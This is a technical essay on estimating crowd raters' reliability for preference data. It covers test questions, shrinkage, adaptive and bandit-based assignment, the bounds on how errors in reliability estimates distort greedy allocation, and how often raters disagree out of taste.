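The direct way to measure raters' reliability is to give them test questions. Suppose one rater is right 80% of the time and another 70%, and each answers n questions. The difference between their scores has mean 0.1 and standard deviation √(0.37/n). The normal approximation then gives the chance that the better rater scores higher.

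| Questions each | Chance that the better rater scores higher | Share of a capacity of 20 | Share of a capacity of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64% | 25% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 77% | 100% | 10% |
| 100 | 95% | 500% | 50% |

With five questions, the better rater scores higher 50% of the time, the two tie 27% of the time, and the worse rater scores higher 23% of the time. Spammers are easier to spot, since a rater who is 80% accurate outscores a spammer about 85% of the time after five questions and 98% after 20. Short tests can therefore remove people who guess but can't rank competent raters.

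Tests take time from good raters as well as bad ones. If each rater in Tarable and colleagues' pool can give 20 answers, a five-question test uses 150 of the 600 ratings that the 30 good raters could have given.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on the size of the job. Suppose the collector tests all 300 raters on five questions and keeps those who get all five right. About 62 pass, of whom 18 are good, 39 fair and 5 spammers. Their average error probability is 19%, compared with 34% for the whole pool, and a majority vote of five of them is wrong 5.4% of the time. The test takes 1,500 answers however many comparisons follow. The next table compares testing with spending the same money on random raters, for a small job and for one ten times as large in which each rater has time for 200 answers.

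| | 100 comparisons | 1,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Total answers, including the test | 2,000 | 6,500 |
| Label error with screening, simple majority | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| Label error with random raters, simple majority | about 7% | about 20% |
| Label error with random raters, ideal weights | a little over 1% | about 10% |

On the small job, the test uses three quarters of the budget, and random assignment with joint inference would probably do better. On the large job, screening roughly halves the error, even compared with ideal weights.

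Li and Liu's method of testing everyone and hiring a few people also seems to save answers by this count. Testing 39 people on ten bird photographs and having nine of them label all 108 takes 390 plus 972 answers, or 1,362. Having all 39 label everything would take 4,212. Li and Liu left the test out of their budget because they assumed that the platform or the collector already required a qualifying exam. In their simulations with tests of 3 to 45 questions, every selection method became more accurate as the test got longer.

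Liu, Steyvers and Ihler study the same trade-off in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing* for numerical estimates such as prices, where each extra test item leaves fewer answers for the items of interest. Bragg, Mausam and Weld report in *Optimal Testing for Crowd Workers* that collectors typically make a flat 10–30% of every rater's questions test questions, which they call arbitrary and wasteful. A rater with time for 20 answers would get two to six test questions, and even six would put the 80% rater ahead of the 70% rater only 66% of the time. Testing longer where the decision is close would be better, since a rater who misses four of the first five test questions hardly needs a sixth.

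### Lucky scores and shrinkage

Suppose 100 raters are all right 70% of the time, and each answers five test questions. About 17 get all five right, since 0.7⁵ is 0.168. A collector who hires by score would choose these 17, and the log-odds vote would again give them infinite weight. Their estimated error rate is zero, but a majority vote among three of them is wrong 21.6% of the time.

This is a selection effect. Each score is right on average before the collector looks at it, but the highest scores are the ones that luck has raised most. Longer tests help. With ten questions, only about three of the 100 would get a perfect score, but with 20, three or four would still score at least 18 and look 90% reliable.

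Selecting by score still helps when raters differ in reliability. If 20 of the raters are right 90% of the time and the other 80 are right 70% of the time, about 12 of the better group and 13 of the others get five out of five. Hiring the perfect scorers raises the share of better raters from 20% to 47%. However, the raw estimate for each perfect scorer is 100%, while their average reliability is 79%.

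The usual correction is shrinkage, which moves each score towards the pool average, and moves it further when the rater has answered fewer questions. A simple version adds imaginary test answers. With a pool average of 70% and ten imaginary answers, the estimate is

(correct answers + 7)/(questions + 10).

| Test score | Raw estimate | Raw weight | Shrunk estimate | Shrunk weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
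| 3 of 5 | 60% | 0.41 | 67% | 0.69 |
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 1.39 | 73% | 1.01 |
| 5 of 5 | 100% | infinite | 80% | 1.39 |
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 2.20 | 87% | 1.87 |

Shrinkage makes the voting weights of the raters with five questions each more sensible, but it doesn't change their order, because a higher score always gives a higher estimate. It changes the order only when raters took tests of different lengths. Here the rater who got 5 of 5 right drops behind the one who got 45 of 50. Raters who join late or get less work soon have shorter records than the rest, so during a long project shrinkage affects who gets the next comparison.

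Li and Liu's correction doesn't have this effect on perfect scores. It subtracts a variance estimate from each rater's contribution, and that estimate is zero for a rater who has made no mistakes. The rater with 5 of 5 correct therefore keeps a contribution of 1, while the rater with 45 of 50 gets 0.63.

How far to shrink the scores depends on how much the raters differ in reliability. If all of them are 70% reliable, luck alone gives five-question scores a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. A collector who sees roughly that spread has little evidence that the raters differ, and should shrink the scores nearly all the way. Ten imaginary answers would suit a pool whose true reliabilities have a standard deviation of about 14 points.

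Published methods vary a great deal in how much they adjust a rater's early score. *Bandit-Based Task Assignment for Heterogeneous Crowdsourcing* (Zhang, Ma and Sugiyama, 2015) describes two examples. OptKG starts each rater with four right answers and one wrong, so a rater who then gets 5 of 5 right has an estimated accuracy of 90%. CrowdSense starts each rater with 100 right and 100 wrong, which pulls estimates towards 50% whatever the pool average is, and the same rater's estimate is 51%.

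### Testing raters as they arrive

*Adaptive Task Assignment for Crowdsourced Classification* (Ho, Jabbari and Vaughan, 2013) combines test questions with capacity limits. In its model, raters arrive one at a time, state their capacity and don't come back. The comparisons fall into known subjects, and a rater is equally reliable on every comparison within a subject. The method minimizes the number of ratings needed to keep label error within an acceptable level, ε, whereas the greedy algorithm maximizes information for a fixed budget.

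Ho and colleagues, like Li and Liu, count each rating as (1 − 2p)², where p is the rater's probability of error. They show that a vote with weights 1 − 2p has an error of at most ε if its raters' contributions add up to at least 2 ln(1/ε). Because this condition is a sum, linear programming can handle it together with the capacities. The condition is cautious, however. For a 5% error, the total must be about 6, which takes ten raters who are each wrong 10% of the time, although a simple majority of three such raters is wrong only 2.8% of the time.

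The assignment has four steps.

1. A preliminary group of raters answers test questions on every subject.
2. The collector treats this group as a sample of everyone who will arrive and solves the linear program for it. The solution gives each comparison a price, x, which is higher when raters who can judge that comparison well are scarce.
3. Each later rater takes the same test, and the collector calculates (1 − 2p)²x − 1 for every comparison.
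4. The rater gets the comparisons with the highest values, up to capacity, and none with a negative value.

The prices make the greedy algorithm less likely to waste a versatile rater, because a comparison that few people can judge has a high price and gets that rater first.

Errors in the test scores can be expensive. In one of Ho and colleagues' examples, three raters are perfect, everyone else contributes only 0.0001 per rating, and each comparison needs a total of about 3. If the estimates for the perfect raters add up to 2.9, the program assigns about 1,000 nearly useless raters to each comparison to make up the missing 0.1. Ho and colleagues avoid this by lowering the required total to allow for estimation error, which makes the final labels somewhat less accurate.

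Their guarantee also needs far longer tests than anyone would give. The number of questions per subject must be at least

8 ln(4TR/δ)/q²,

where T is the number of subjects, R the number of raters tested, δ the acceptable chance of failure, and q a lower bound on the average contribution of the ratings that a comparison gets in the best assignment. Their first simulation has one subject and 390 raters. In its mixed pool, useful raters are right 70% of the time, so q is 0.16. With δ at 5%, the formula gives about 3,200 questions per rater, which is 16 times each rater's capacity of 200. Ho and colleagues used 20.

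The simulation had 1,000 comparisons, and testing the raters took 7,800 answers. Ho and colleagues compared their method with random assignment followed by Karger and colleagues' joint inference, giving both the same total number of answers. Their method did worse when every rater was right 64% of the time, because there were no differences in reliability for the tests to detect. It did better when half the raters guessed and the other half were right 70% of the time.

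Both pools have a collective quality of 0.08, and removing the spammers from the mixed one doubles this to 0.16. Each later rating is then as useful as two from randomly chosen raters, so the test saves more answers than it uses once the total passes about 15,600, or sooner if joint inference falls short of ideal weights. This gain is compatible with Karger and colleagues' worst-case limit on adaptive assignment, which concerns only the order of growth.

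Ho and colleagues report that their method quickly learned to stop assigning work to the spammers. A 20-question test can't separate the two groups as cleanly. About 77% of the useful raters score 13 or more, but so do 13% of the spammers. Another 13% of the spammers score seven or fewer, and squaring 1 − 2p makes them look as useful as raters who score 13 or more. Li and Liu's uncorrected score had the same problem.

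In a second simulation, each rater was skilled at only one of up to three subjects. Random assignment got worse quickly as the number of subjects grew, while the adaptive method declined much more slowly, even counting the ten test questions it used per subject.

### Learning from agreement

Zhang and colleagues score raters by how often they agree with the others, without using test questions. They treat assignment as a bandit problem, in which the collector must choose between the raters who have scored best so far and others who might be better.

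Their method first has every rater answer a few of the same comparisons in each subject and counts how often each rater disagrees with the majority. It then repeatedly takes the comparison whose weighted vote is closest to a tie and picks a rater for it at random. Raters who have disagreed with the vote more often on that subject are less likely to be picked. At first the chances are nearly equal, so most raters get some work. Later the work goes mainly to those who agree with the vote.

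In simulations with 30 to 50 raters and up to 15 ratings per item, Zhang and colleagues varied the length of the opening phase. One shared comparison per subject used about 2% of the full budget and gave better results than none. Ten per subject used 17–22% of the budget. Accuracy started lower with ten, but in most of the pools with spammers or hostile raters it ended higher than with shorter opening phases. When raters were right 90% of the time on one subject and 60% on the others, nearly every method did well.

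The guarantee for this method limits its regret, which is the number of extra disagreements compared with always using the best rater for each subject. The limit grows with the square root of the budget, so average regret per rating falls towards zero. The limit is loose for budgets like those in the simulations. With 30 raters, three subjects and about 5,200 ratings, it allows roughly 2,500 extra disagreements. The benchmark also assumes that one person can answer everything in a subject, which capacity limits would rule out.

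Zhang and colleagues also used the RTE dataset of sentence pairs, on which all the methods performed very well. Their experiment needed an answer from each of 164 people to each of 800 items, but the dataset has only ten human answers per item. They used an algorithm to fill in the rest, about 94% of the total.

Zhao, Zhang and Sukthankar (2014), in *An Active Learning Approach for Jointly Estimating Worker Performance and Annotation Reliability*, provide better evidence about real people. They used 3,572 answers from 20 people who had judged whether the smiles in 160 photographs were genuine. Each photograph began with two answers from random raters. The method then repeatedly took the most uncertain photograph and gave it to the rater with the highest estimated skill who hadn't yet judged it. Accuracy reached 75% after 500 answers, while random assignment took 1,000. (Calling every smile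 false would have been right 64% of the time.)

Always using the top-ranked rater did about as well here as sometimes trying someone else. The first round had given each rater about 16 photographs, so the method began with some evidence on everyone. In a simulation with a wider range of skill, trying other raters half the time gave a better ranking of the whole pool. Ranking the whole pool well matters more when raters' capacities are limited, because the collector soon has to use the tenth-best rater as well as the best.

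### Choosing when to ask and whom

*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) studies rater selection and adds the option of asking nobody. Its model, the Hidden Utility Bandit, contains items, arms and raters, which the paper calls teachers. The raters all agree on each item's utility, but the system can't observe it. Each arm produces items at random from its own fixed distribution. Each rater has a cost and also a rationality, β, which is the same β as in the rater-specific Bradley-Terry formula.

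The state consists of the items' utilities and the arms' distributions, and it never changes. At each step the system can take one of two kinds of action:

- pull an arm, which shows which item came out and earns its utility without revealing how much that was;
- query a rater, which costs that rater's fee and gives a preference between two randomly chosen items.

The aim is to maximise total utility minus fees, with later steps counting for less. Active Teacher Selection keeps a probability for each possible state, updates the probabilities after every observation, and simulates sequences of future actions before choosing the next one. In the earlier *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023), Barnett, Freedman and colleagues looked only one answer ahead and assumed the raters' rationality was known in advance.

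In this model, a less accurate rater can be more useful than a more accurate one. Suppose A is known to be better than B, but the gap in utility could be either 3 or 1. A rater with a β of 50 prefers A almost every time either way. A rater with a β of 0.5 prefers A 82% of the time if the gap is 3 and 62% if it is 1, so how often this rater errs indicates the size of the gap. If each rater instead has a fixed error probability, as in the information objective, a more accurate rater is always at least as informative.

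In the main experiment, a recommender chooses among three conferences for a student. The items are three types of paper, and the raters are three professors with β of 0, 0.01 and 50. Freedman and colleagues ran 20 versions of the problem 25 times each, for 1,000 steps. Active Teacher Selection earned the highest discounted reward and learned the utilities most accurately. The main alternatives explored at random for 50, 100 or 200 steps and then stuck with the conference that looked best. They usually found the best conference too, but earned less reward. A system that could decide when to ask but got a random professor typically failed to find the best conference.

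The three professors make this an easy test of rater selection, because one is nearly perfect and the other two practically guess. With a utility gap of 6, the professor at 0.01 is right only 51.5% of the time. The fixed-exploration methods had to rely on that professor, which probably explains part of their deficit. The professor's mistakes could hardly have helped either, because it would take around 40,000 answers to distinguish two utility gaps that differ by 2.

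Freedman and colleagues also varied the fees. As queries became more expensive, the system queried raters less often, took longer to find the best conference, and earned slightly less total reward. In a second application, a simulated vaccine trial, medical tests costing from $1.20 to $62 replaced the raters. Active Teacher Selection identified the best vaccine, but a method that vaccinated at random and never ran a test earned slightly more during the trial, since buying information can cost more than it returns if the project ends before anyone uses it.

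This planning assumes each rater's β is known. To estimate it, Freedman and colleagues propose asking every rater about the same pair of items. If a rater chooses the worse item with probability P, the estimate is ln(1/P − 1), up to a scaling factor that is the same for all raters. This is the log-odds weight again, so a rater who makes no mistakes on a short test gets an infinite β. Measuring P also requires many independent answers to the same question, but people tend to remember their earlier answers.

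They tested the estimate in a simulation of 1,000 random steps with two raters, whose β values were 0.01 and 1. After rescaling so that the higher estimate equalled 1, the mean squared error was 0.061, which they call accurate. This corresponds to a root mean squared error of about 0.25, which is small enough to tell these two raters apart but too large to distinguish two competent ones. They didn't run the recommender with estimates of this quality or account for the effort of collecting them, so the results don't show how much of the advantage would remain. They mention that the system could treat β as another unknown in the state, but this makes the planning problem larger and harder to solve.

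The method also works at a much smaller scale than a language model. It tracks exact probabilities over a small table of utilities, whereas a neural reward model would need approximations. It sets no limit on how many questions each rater can answer, so the system can keep asking the best professor as long as it pays the fee.

### Delay and changing effort

Waiting for answers slows collection. Karger and colleagues point out that a fixed assignment lets all the raters work in parallel. If a rating takes five minutes, 300 raters can produce 6,000 ratings in under two hours, while a method that waits for each rating before assigning the next would need 500 hours. Updating in batches avoids most of the delay. If a project delivers data weekly for six weeks, the collector can change the assignment five times, although spammers keep their share of the work until the next update.

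Raters may also behave differently on tests. A rater who recognises the test questions can answer them carefully and rush the rest, and repeated questions are easy to recognise. Mixing new test questions into ordinary work makes them harder to spot, but the collector then needs a steady supply of questions with known answers, which may not be available for preference data.

Even an accurate score goes out of date. Slivkins and Vaughan (2013) note in *Online Decision Making in Crowdsourcing Markets* that raters' skill can change as they practise, and that their effort can change too. A rater who passed in the first week may be careless by the fourth. The collector can give recent answers more weight, but each estimate then rests on less data. If only the last 20 test answers count, the collector will correctly tell the 80% rater from the 70% one at most 77% of the time, however long the project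 runs.

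## How an error in a reliability estimate changes the allocation

Some reliability estimates will be wrong whether a collector tests raters, tracks how often they agree or relies on old approval ratings. The four views differ on how much harm this does. Some small errors give work to the wrong people, even though some large ones leave the allocation unchanged. Except where a source is named, the bounds and examples below are calculated from stated assumptions, not taken from published results.

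### A bound with no factor for the number of ratings

Let f be the true objective and F the plug-in objective. Assume that F is monotone and submodular, that F(∅) = 0, and that for every permitted allocation S

a × f(S) ≤ F(S) ≤ b × f(S).

Let G be the allocation that greedy finds using F, and O the best allocation under f. Then:

- F(G) ≥ F(O)/2, because greedy reaches at least half the best value of F, and O cannot exceed that best value;
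- F(O) ≥ a × f(O);
- f(G) ≥ F(G)/b.

Together these give

f(G) ≥ (a/(2b)) × f(O).

If F is always within 10% of f, this gives 0.9/2.2, the 41% from earlier. Horel and Singer's general bound gives about 0.4% with 1,000 ratings. The number of ratings doesn't affect the 41% because the error enters only twice, in converting from f to F and back, and not at every step.

The argument never uses the submodularity of f, so it also applies to label accuracy. The guarantee of one half does not carry over, but a weaker one does when every rater is clearly better than a coin toss. Let f be the gain in label accuracy over guessing, summed over comparisons, and let F be information. Suppose the collector knows the reliabilities, uses the best voting rule, and has no rater who is wrong more than 30% of the time. Information in bits is then between 0.59 and 2 times the accuracy gain, so greedy on information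 achieves at least 0.59/4, or 15%, of the best possible accuracy gain. If no rater is wrong more than 10% of the time, the figure is 33%.

### From error probabilities to a and b

To find a and b for a pool of raters, it helps to have an objective with a simple formula. Let v = (1 − 2p)², and let x be the sum of v over a comparison's raters. Ho and colleagues' limit on label error is then e^(−x/2), so a collector can score each comparison as

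φ(x) = 1 − e^(−x/2)

and add up the scores. The function φ starts at zero and flattens as x grows, so the total is monotone and submodular whatever the estimates are.

Suppose every estimated v is between a and b times the true one, with a at most 1 and b at least 1. If the true sum for a comparison is x, the estimated sum is between ax and bx. Because φ rises more slowly as x grows, reducing x to ax keeps at least a fraction a of the score, and raising it to bx multiplies the score by at most b. The estimated objective is therefore also between a and b times the true one, so the bound a/(2b) applies.

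The flattening often reduces the distortion. For three raters at 0.1, x = 1.92 and the score is 0.62. Doubling every v raises the score to 0.85, which is only 1.4 times as high.

The ratio of estimated to true v depends heavily on how good the rater is. In each row below, the estimate of p is 0.05 too low.

| True p | Estimated p | True v | Estimated v | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.3 |
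| 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 1.4 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 1.6 |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 2.3 |
| 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 4 |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.01 | infinite |

Estimating 0.40 for a rater whose true error probability is 0.45 quadruples v and cuts the guarantee to 12.5%, even if every other estimate is exact. The guarantee disappears if the collector mistakes a spammer for a useful rater, because b is then infinite, or a useful rater for a spammer, because a is then zero.

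Sometimes the real loss is just as bad. If the estimates rank the spammers first, and the spammers have time for the whole job, the labels are worthless. But the bound is equally empty when there is one misjudged spammer in a pool of 300, which can do little harm. A sharper version counts the spammers separately. If misjudged spammers can supply at most m ratings, and a and b describe everyone else, then

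f(G) ≥ (a × f(O)/2 − m × φ(v̂))/b,

where v̂ is the highest value the collector assigns to any of them. This holds because each spammer's rating can inflate F by at most φ(v̂).

Suppose 30 raters have a true value of 0.1 and five others are spammers, but all 35 have an estimate of 0.1. Each can judge 20 comparisons, and the collector buys three ratings for each of 200 comparisons. The best allocation scores 123. The spammers can supply 100 ratings, which inflate F by at most 27, so greedy is guaranteed a score of at least 123/2 − 27 = 34.5, about 28% of the best score. If greedy breaks ties at random, it averages about 89% of the best score.

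Ho and colleagues measure the error differently, in a way that also accounts for the vote. If no estimate of p is off by more than t, no v is off by more than 4t. Their method aims for a label error of ε, and with estimates of this quality it guarantees only

ε^((1 − 4t/v₁)(1 − 4t/v₂)).

Here v₁ is a lower limit on the average v of the ratings in the best assignment, and v₂ is the average in the assignment actually made. The first factor comes from lowering the required total so that underestimates don't lead to needless hiring. The second comes from voting with the wrong weights. With a target of 1% and raters at 0.1, an error of 0.01 in the estimates raises the guaranteed label error to 1.7%, and an error of 0.05 raises it to 11%. With raters at 0.3, an error of 0.01 raises it to 7.5%. Weak raters need more accurate estimates because the same error is larger relative to what they contribute.

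### A guarantee computed after the fact

The collector doesn't know the true reliabilities, so cannot calculate a and b exactly. *Robust Influence Maximization* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2016) solved a similar problem in marketing, where a company gives free samples to a few people and hopes that word spreads through their social network. The company knows only a range for the probability that one person influences another. Chen and colleagues run greedy twice, once with every probability at the bottom of its range and once with every probability at the top, and keep the solution with the higher value when every probability is at the bottom.

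The method carries over to raters. Its pessimistic run is the worst-case planning described earlier, and the optimistic run adds a limit on how much better any other allocation could be. Whatever the true reliabilities within the ranges, the chosen allocation is worth at least its pessimistic value, and the best allocation is worth at most twice what greedy finds under the optimistic ones. The guarantee is therefore half of

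(pessimistic value of the chosen allocation)/(optimistic value of the optimistic greedy allocation).

Both values are known once greedy has run. (Chen and colleagues have only a size limit, so their guarantee has 1 − 1/e in place of one half.)

For a rater who gets 10 of 100 test questions wrong, the usual 95% range for p is 0.049 to 0.176. If every rater has this record and each comparison gets one rating, the guarantee is 23%. With three ratings per comparison it rises to 35%, because information levels off as ratings accumulate. For a rater who gets 1 of 10 wrong, the range is 0.003 to 0.445, and with single ratings the guarantee is below 0.5%. (About one in twenty such ranges misses the true value, so a strict guarantee for a large pool needs wider ones.)

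Chen and colleagues also found that their guarantee fell quickly as the ranges widened, and that in some networks no choice of people can do well under every possible set of probabilities. Yet ten test questions gave good results in Tarable and colleagues' scenario with 90 raters. The guarantee is so much lower because it covers the worst case, where every chosen rater is as bad as the range permits and every rejected rater is as good as it permits.

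### Errors of size and errors of order

Suppose all comparisons are equally hard, each rater's error probability is the same on every comparison, and each comparison gets one rating. Greedy gives the work to the rater with the lowest estimated error probability until that rater has no time left, then moves to the next. It uses the estimates only to rank raters, so estimates of 0.30 and 0.31 produce the same allocation as estimates of 0.10 and 0.40.

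The value of the allocation is a plain sum here, because no two ratings overlap. *Approximate Submodularity and Its Implications in Discrete Optimization* (2019) credits Edmonds with the 1971 result that greedy maximises a plain sum exactly over a matroid. A collector whose estimates are in the right order therefore gets the best allocation, however wrong the numbers are. If every estimated v is half its true value, for example, the bound a/(2b) guarantees only 25% of the best possible value, but the collector still gets the full amount.

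This is nearly true with several ratings per comparison. But the best-rated person with time left may already have judged the comparisons that most need another rating. The greedy algorithm then compares a less useful rating from that person with one from the next-best-rated person, and its choice depends on the sizes of the estimates. This usually changes only the order in which people get work.

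Take ten raters, five at 0.1 and five at 0.4, who can each judge 10 comparisons. Each of 50 comparisons needs one rating, so five raters do all the labeling.

| Good raters among the five chosen | Label error |
|---|---|
| 5 | 10% |
| 4 | 16% |
| 3 | 22% |
| 2 | 28% |
| 1 | 34% |
| 0 | 40% |

Uniform allocation gives every rater five comparisons, and the label error is 25%. Greedy allocation has a lower error whenever it chooses more good raters than poor ones. On average, even one test question per rater is enough for this. If the collector breaks ties at random, about three of the five chosen raters are good, and the average label error is 22%. With five questions per rater, about four are good and the average error is 16%.

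Estimation errors have an effect only when they change which raters are hired. A collector who ranks the five good raters in the wrong order still hires all five. Confusing similar raters is the most common mistake and adds the least label error. If no estimate is off by more than t, a wrongly hired rater's true error probability is at most 2t above that of the rater they displaced, so the label error is at most 2t above the best possible. In the ten-rater pool, estimation errors smaller than 0.15 don't increase the label error, because they cannot move a poor rater ahead of a good one.

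This differs greatly from the a/(2b) bound for the rater whose error probability is 0.45 but is estimated at 0.40. The mistake quadruples v, but if the other estimates are right, this rater can only displace someone whose error probability is at least 0.40. The mistake therefore adds at most 5 percentage points to the error rate on the comparisons this rater judges.

These results suggest that rough estimates are enough if the errors are small or affect all raters alike. They don't extend to errors that reverse the ranking of raters, such as those from a test that rewards the wrong skill. In the ten-rater pool, such a test raises the label error to 40%, well above what a collector with no estimates would get.

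### How much of the pool's capacity the job needs

The ranking matters because some raters are assigned no work. The ten raters can supply 100 ratings in total, and as the number needed approaches that limit, fewer raters are left out and the estimates have less effect.

| Comparisons, one rating each | Right order | Uniform allocation | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 25% | 40% |
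| 75 | 20% | 25% | 30% |
| 90 | 23% | 25% | 27% |
| 100 | 25% | 25% | 25% |

At 100 comparisons everyone works to the limit, and no estimate, good or bad, can change the average error.

If comparisons get more than one rating, the estimates still affect which raters are paired. Suppose the ten raters use their full capacity to give two ratings to each of 50 comparisons. If the estimates rank the raters correctly, greedy first assigns a good rater to every comparison and then adds a poor one to each. A collector who weighs the answers correctly follows the good rater every time, so the label error is 10%. If the estimates are unrelated to the truth, the pairs are random, both raters are poor in 22% of comparisons, and the label error is 17%.

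When the estimates are reversed, greedy places the poor raters first and then adds the good ones, so each comparison still gets one of each. But a collector who weights the votes by the same reversed estimates follows the poor rater and gets 40% of the labels wrong. Correcting the weights would fix this without buying another rating. With a simple majority vote, the pairing doesn't affect the overall error rate, because breaking ties at random between two raters gives the average of their error rates.

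The evidence for allocating by estimated reliability comes mostly from rater pools with plenty of spare capacity. In Tarable and colleagues' first scenario, five ratings for each of 100 comparisons use only 8% of the ratings the 300 raters could supply. An open platform with thousands of people may resemble this. A vendor that hires a team for a six-week contract probably keeps the whole team busy, so reliability estimates would affect hiring more than the daily assignment of comparisons.

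### Raters with different skills

Good estimates can still help when the pool of raters is fully used, if raters are better at some comparisons than others. The collector then has to choose the comparisons that make the best use of each rater's time, and a ranking of the raters is not enough for that.

Suppose there are two comparisons, one about code and one about tax, and Ana and Ben can each judge one. Their true error probabilities are as follows.

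| | Code | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Ben | 0.15 | 0.40 |

With these numbers, the greedy algorithm assigns Ana to tax, where she supplies 0.53 bits. It then assigns Ben to code, where he supplies 0.39 bits. The average label error is 12.5%.

Suppose the collector estimates Ana's error on tax at 0.12 and has everything else right. The estimates still correctly rank Ana ahead of Ben on both subjects, but code now looks like her better subject, so greedy allocation assigns her there. Ben would add only 0.03 bits on tax but 0.16 bits as a second opinion on code, so he is assigned to code too. Nobody judges the tax comparison, so its label is a guess. An error of 0.02 in one estimate therefore raises the average label error to about 30%.

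The a/(2b) bound still holds. The plug-in objective is between 0.89 and 1 times the true one, so greedy must keep at least 44% of the best information, and it keeps 72%. The loss comes from a weakness that appeared earlier even with perfect estimates: greedy may use a versatile rater where a specialist would do. When two of the versatile rater's options are nearly tied, a small error can cause or prevent this, depending on its direction.

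An error that affects a whole subject also changes the allocation. If the test questions on tax are too easy, everyone looks better at tax than they are. The ranking within each subject stays correct, but the greedy algorithm assigns versatile raters to tax first and may leave code to weaker ones. If skill didn't depend on the subject, an easy test would be harmless as long as everyone took it.

Correctly ranking every rater-comparison pair by error probability isn't always enough to find the best allocation. Suppose Ana's error probability is 0.10 on code and 0.20 on tax, while Ben's is 0.15 on code and 0.40 on tax. If each takes one comparison, putting Ana on tax and Ben on code is better, because their error probabilities then add up to 0.35 instead of 0.50. If the collector instead estimates Ben at 0.28 on code and Ana at 0.29 on tax, and gets the other two right, all four numbers keep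 their order. But the better assignment now appears to total 0.57, so a collector who minimises the total picks the worse one, which still totals 0.50.

### Spending part of the budget at random

A collector who suspects that the order is wrong can hedge by spending a share s of the budget on uniform allocation and assigning the rest greedily. For any monotone submodular objective, the combined allocation's average value is at least s times that of uniform allocation with the full budget, however bad the estimates are.

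To see why, suppose we draw a full uniform allocation and put its ratings in random order. By diminishing returns, each rating adds on average no more than the one before it, so the first share s of them provides at least a share s of the total value. Later greedy ratings can't lower this floor. Buchbinder, Feldman and Schwartz (2014) state more generally in *Comparing Apples and Oranges* that if a random subset keeps each element with probability s, its expected value is at least s times that of the whole set, even when the choices are not independent.

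The random share of the budget lowers greedy's guarantee when the estimates are good. *Hitting the High Notes* (2020) includes a proof that under a simple size limit, cutting the budget by a share s leaves at least 1 − s of the best possible value. The same bound holds for raters with equal capacities, because the random ratings take at most a share s of each rater's time. Apart from rounding, greedy's guarantee with correct estimates therefore falls from 1/2 to (1 − s)/2 of the best possible value, or from 50% to 40% when a fifth of the budget is random.

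Whether assigning some ratings at random is worthwhile depends on how many ratings each comparison gets. Suppose half the raters have an error rate of 0.1 and half are spammers. With one rating per comparison, the label error is 10% with the right order, 50% with the order reversed, and 30% with uniform allocation. Assigning a fifth of the ratings at random changes the first two figures to 14% and 46%. In the reversed case, accuracy is then 4 percentage points better than guessing, which is exactly a fifth of the 20-point gain from uniform allocation, so no larger share can be guaranteed in general. But random assignment adds 4 points of error when the order is right and removes 4 when it is reversed, so it lowers the expected error only if a reversal is more likely than not.

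The trade is much better with five ratings per comparison. The next table assumes a large pool with the same mix of raters, and a collector who can identify the spammers afterwards and weight the answers accordingly.

| Random ratings out of five | Label error, right order | Label error, reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% | 50% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 30% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 20% |
| 5 | 7.6% | 7.6% |

Assigning one of the five ratings to a random rater raises the error by about 1 percentage point when the estimated order of the raters is right and lowers it by 20 when the order is reversed, so it reduces the expected error if the chance of a reversal is above about 5%. The increase is small because a fifth good rater adds little to the first four, and the decrease is large because the random assignment puts a good rater among spammers. With a simple majority vote, four spammers can outvote one good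 rater, so the random assignment reduces the error in the reversed case only to 42.5%. The chance of a reversal would then have to be above about 11% for the random assignment to reduce the expected error.

Randomly assigned ratings also help a collector with several batches to go, because they connect raters whom greedy allocation would keep apart and so provide the overlap required for Karger and colleagues' inference. If raters estimated to be reliable keep disagreeing with the consensus, the collector can check them with new test questions before assigning the next batch.

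## Whether preference data has a single reliability to estimate

New test questions can correct a wrong reliability estimate only if the rater has a true reliability to estimate. Crowdsourcing models assume so, because they assume that every comparison has a reference answer and that each rater departs from it at some rate. This is reasonable when raters are telling two species of bird apart in photographs. But careful people may disagree about which of two responses to an open-ended prompt is better, and a rater's error probability then depends on whose answer the collector treats as correct.

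### How often raters disagree

MultiPref is a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two crowd workers and two screened experts. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of them. On the 2,885 comparisons where the experts agreed with each other and the crowd workers did too, the expert label still differed from the crowd label 23.6% of the time, and the two groups named opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

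Two other recent datasets used three raters per comparison. In *SocialArena* (2026), which allowed four labels, all three raters agreed on 39% of items and all three differed on 8%. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had experts compare 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, most often on law and least often on the arts.

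An agreement rate doesn't show why people disagree. Suppose every pair of reports has a right answer and each expert gets it wrong 17% of the time. Two experts then agree 0.83² + 0.17² = 72% of the time, close to the observed figure. Now suppose nobody makes mistakes, but 17% of people prefer the other report in every pair. Two people drawn at random again agree 72% of the time. The collector should look for better raters in the first case, but in the second no rater is better than another, and hiring people who agree with the majority only removes the minority's preferences from the data.

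### Taste and plain error

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that most disagreement is a matter of taste. They counted a comparison as diverging if raters preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. Such comparisons made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2, another dataset with several ratings per comparison. They then read samples of these comparisons and recorded the likely causes of disagreement, often more than one per comparison.

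| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Factual errors or broken output | 14% | 24% |

One person can want a short answer about gold and silver necklaces and another a long one without either being mistaken. Zhang and colleagues also found that ordinary reward models trained on data with such disagreements favour one response about as strongly when raters are divided as when they agree, so the models learn one group's taste as if everyone shared it.

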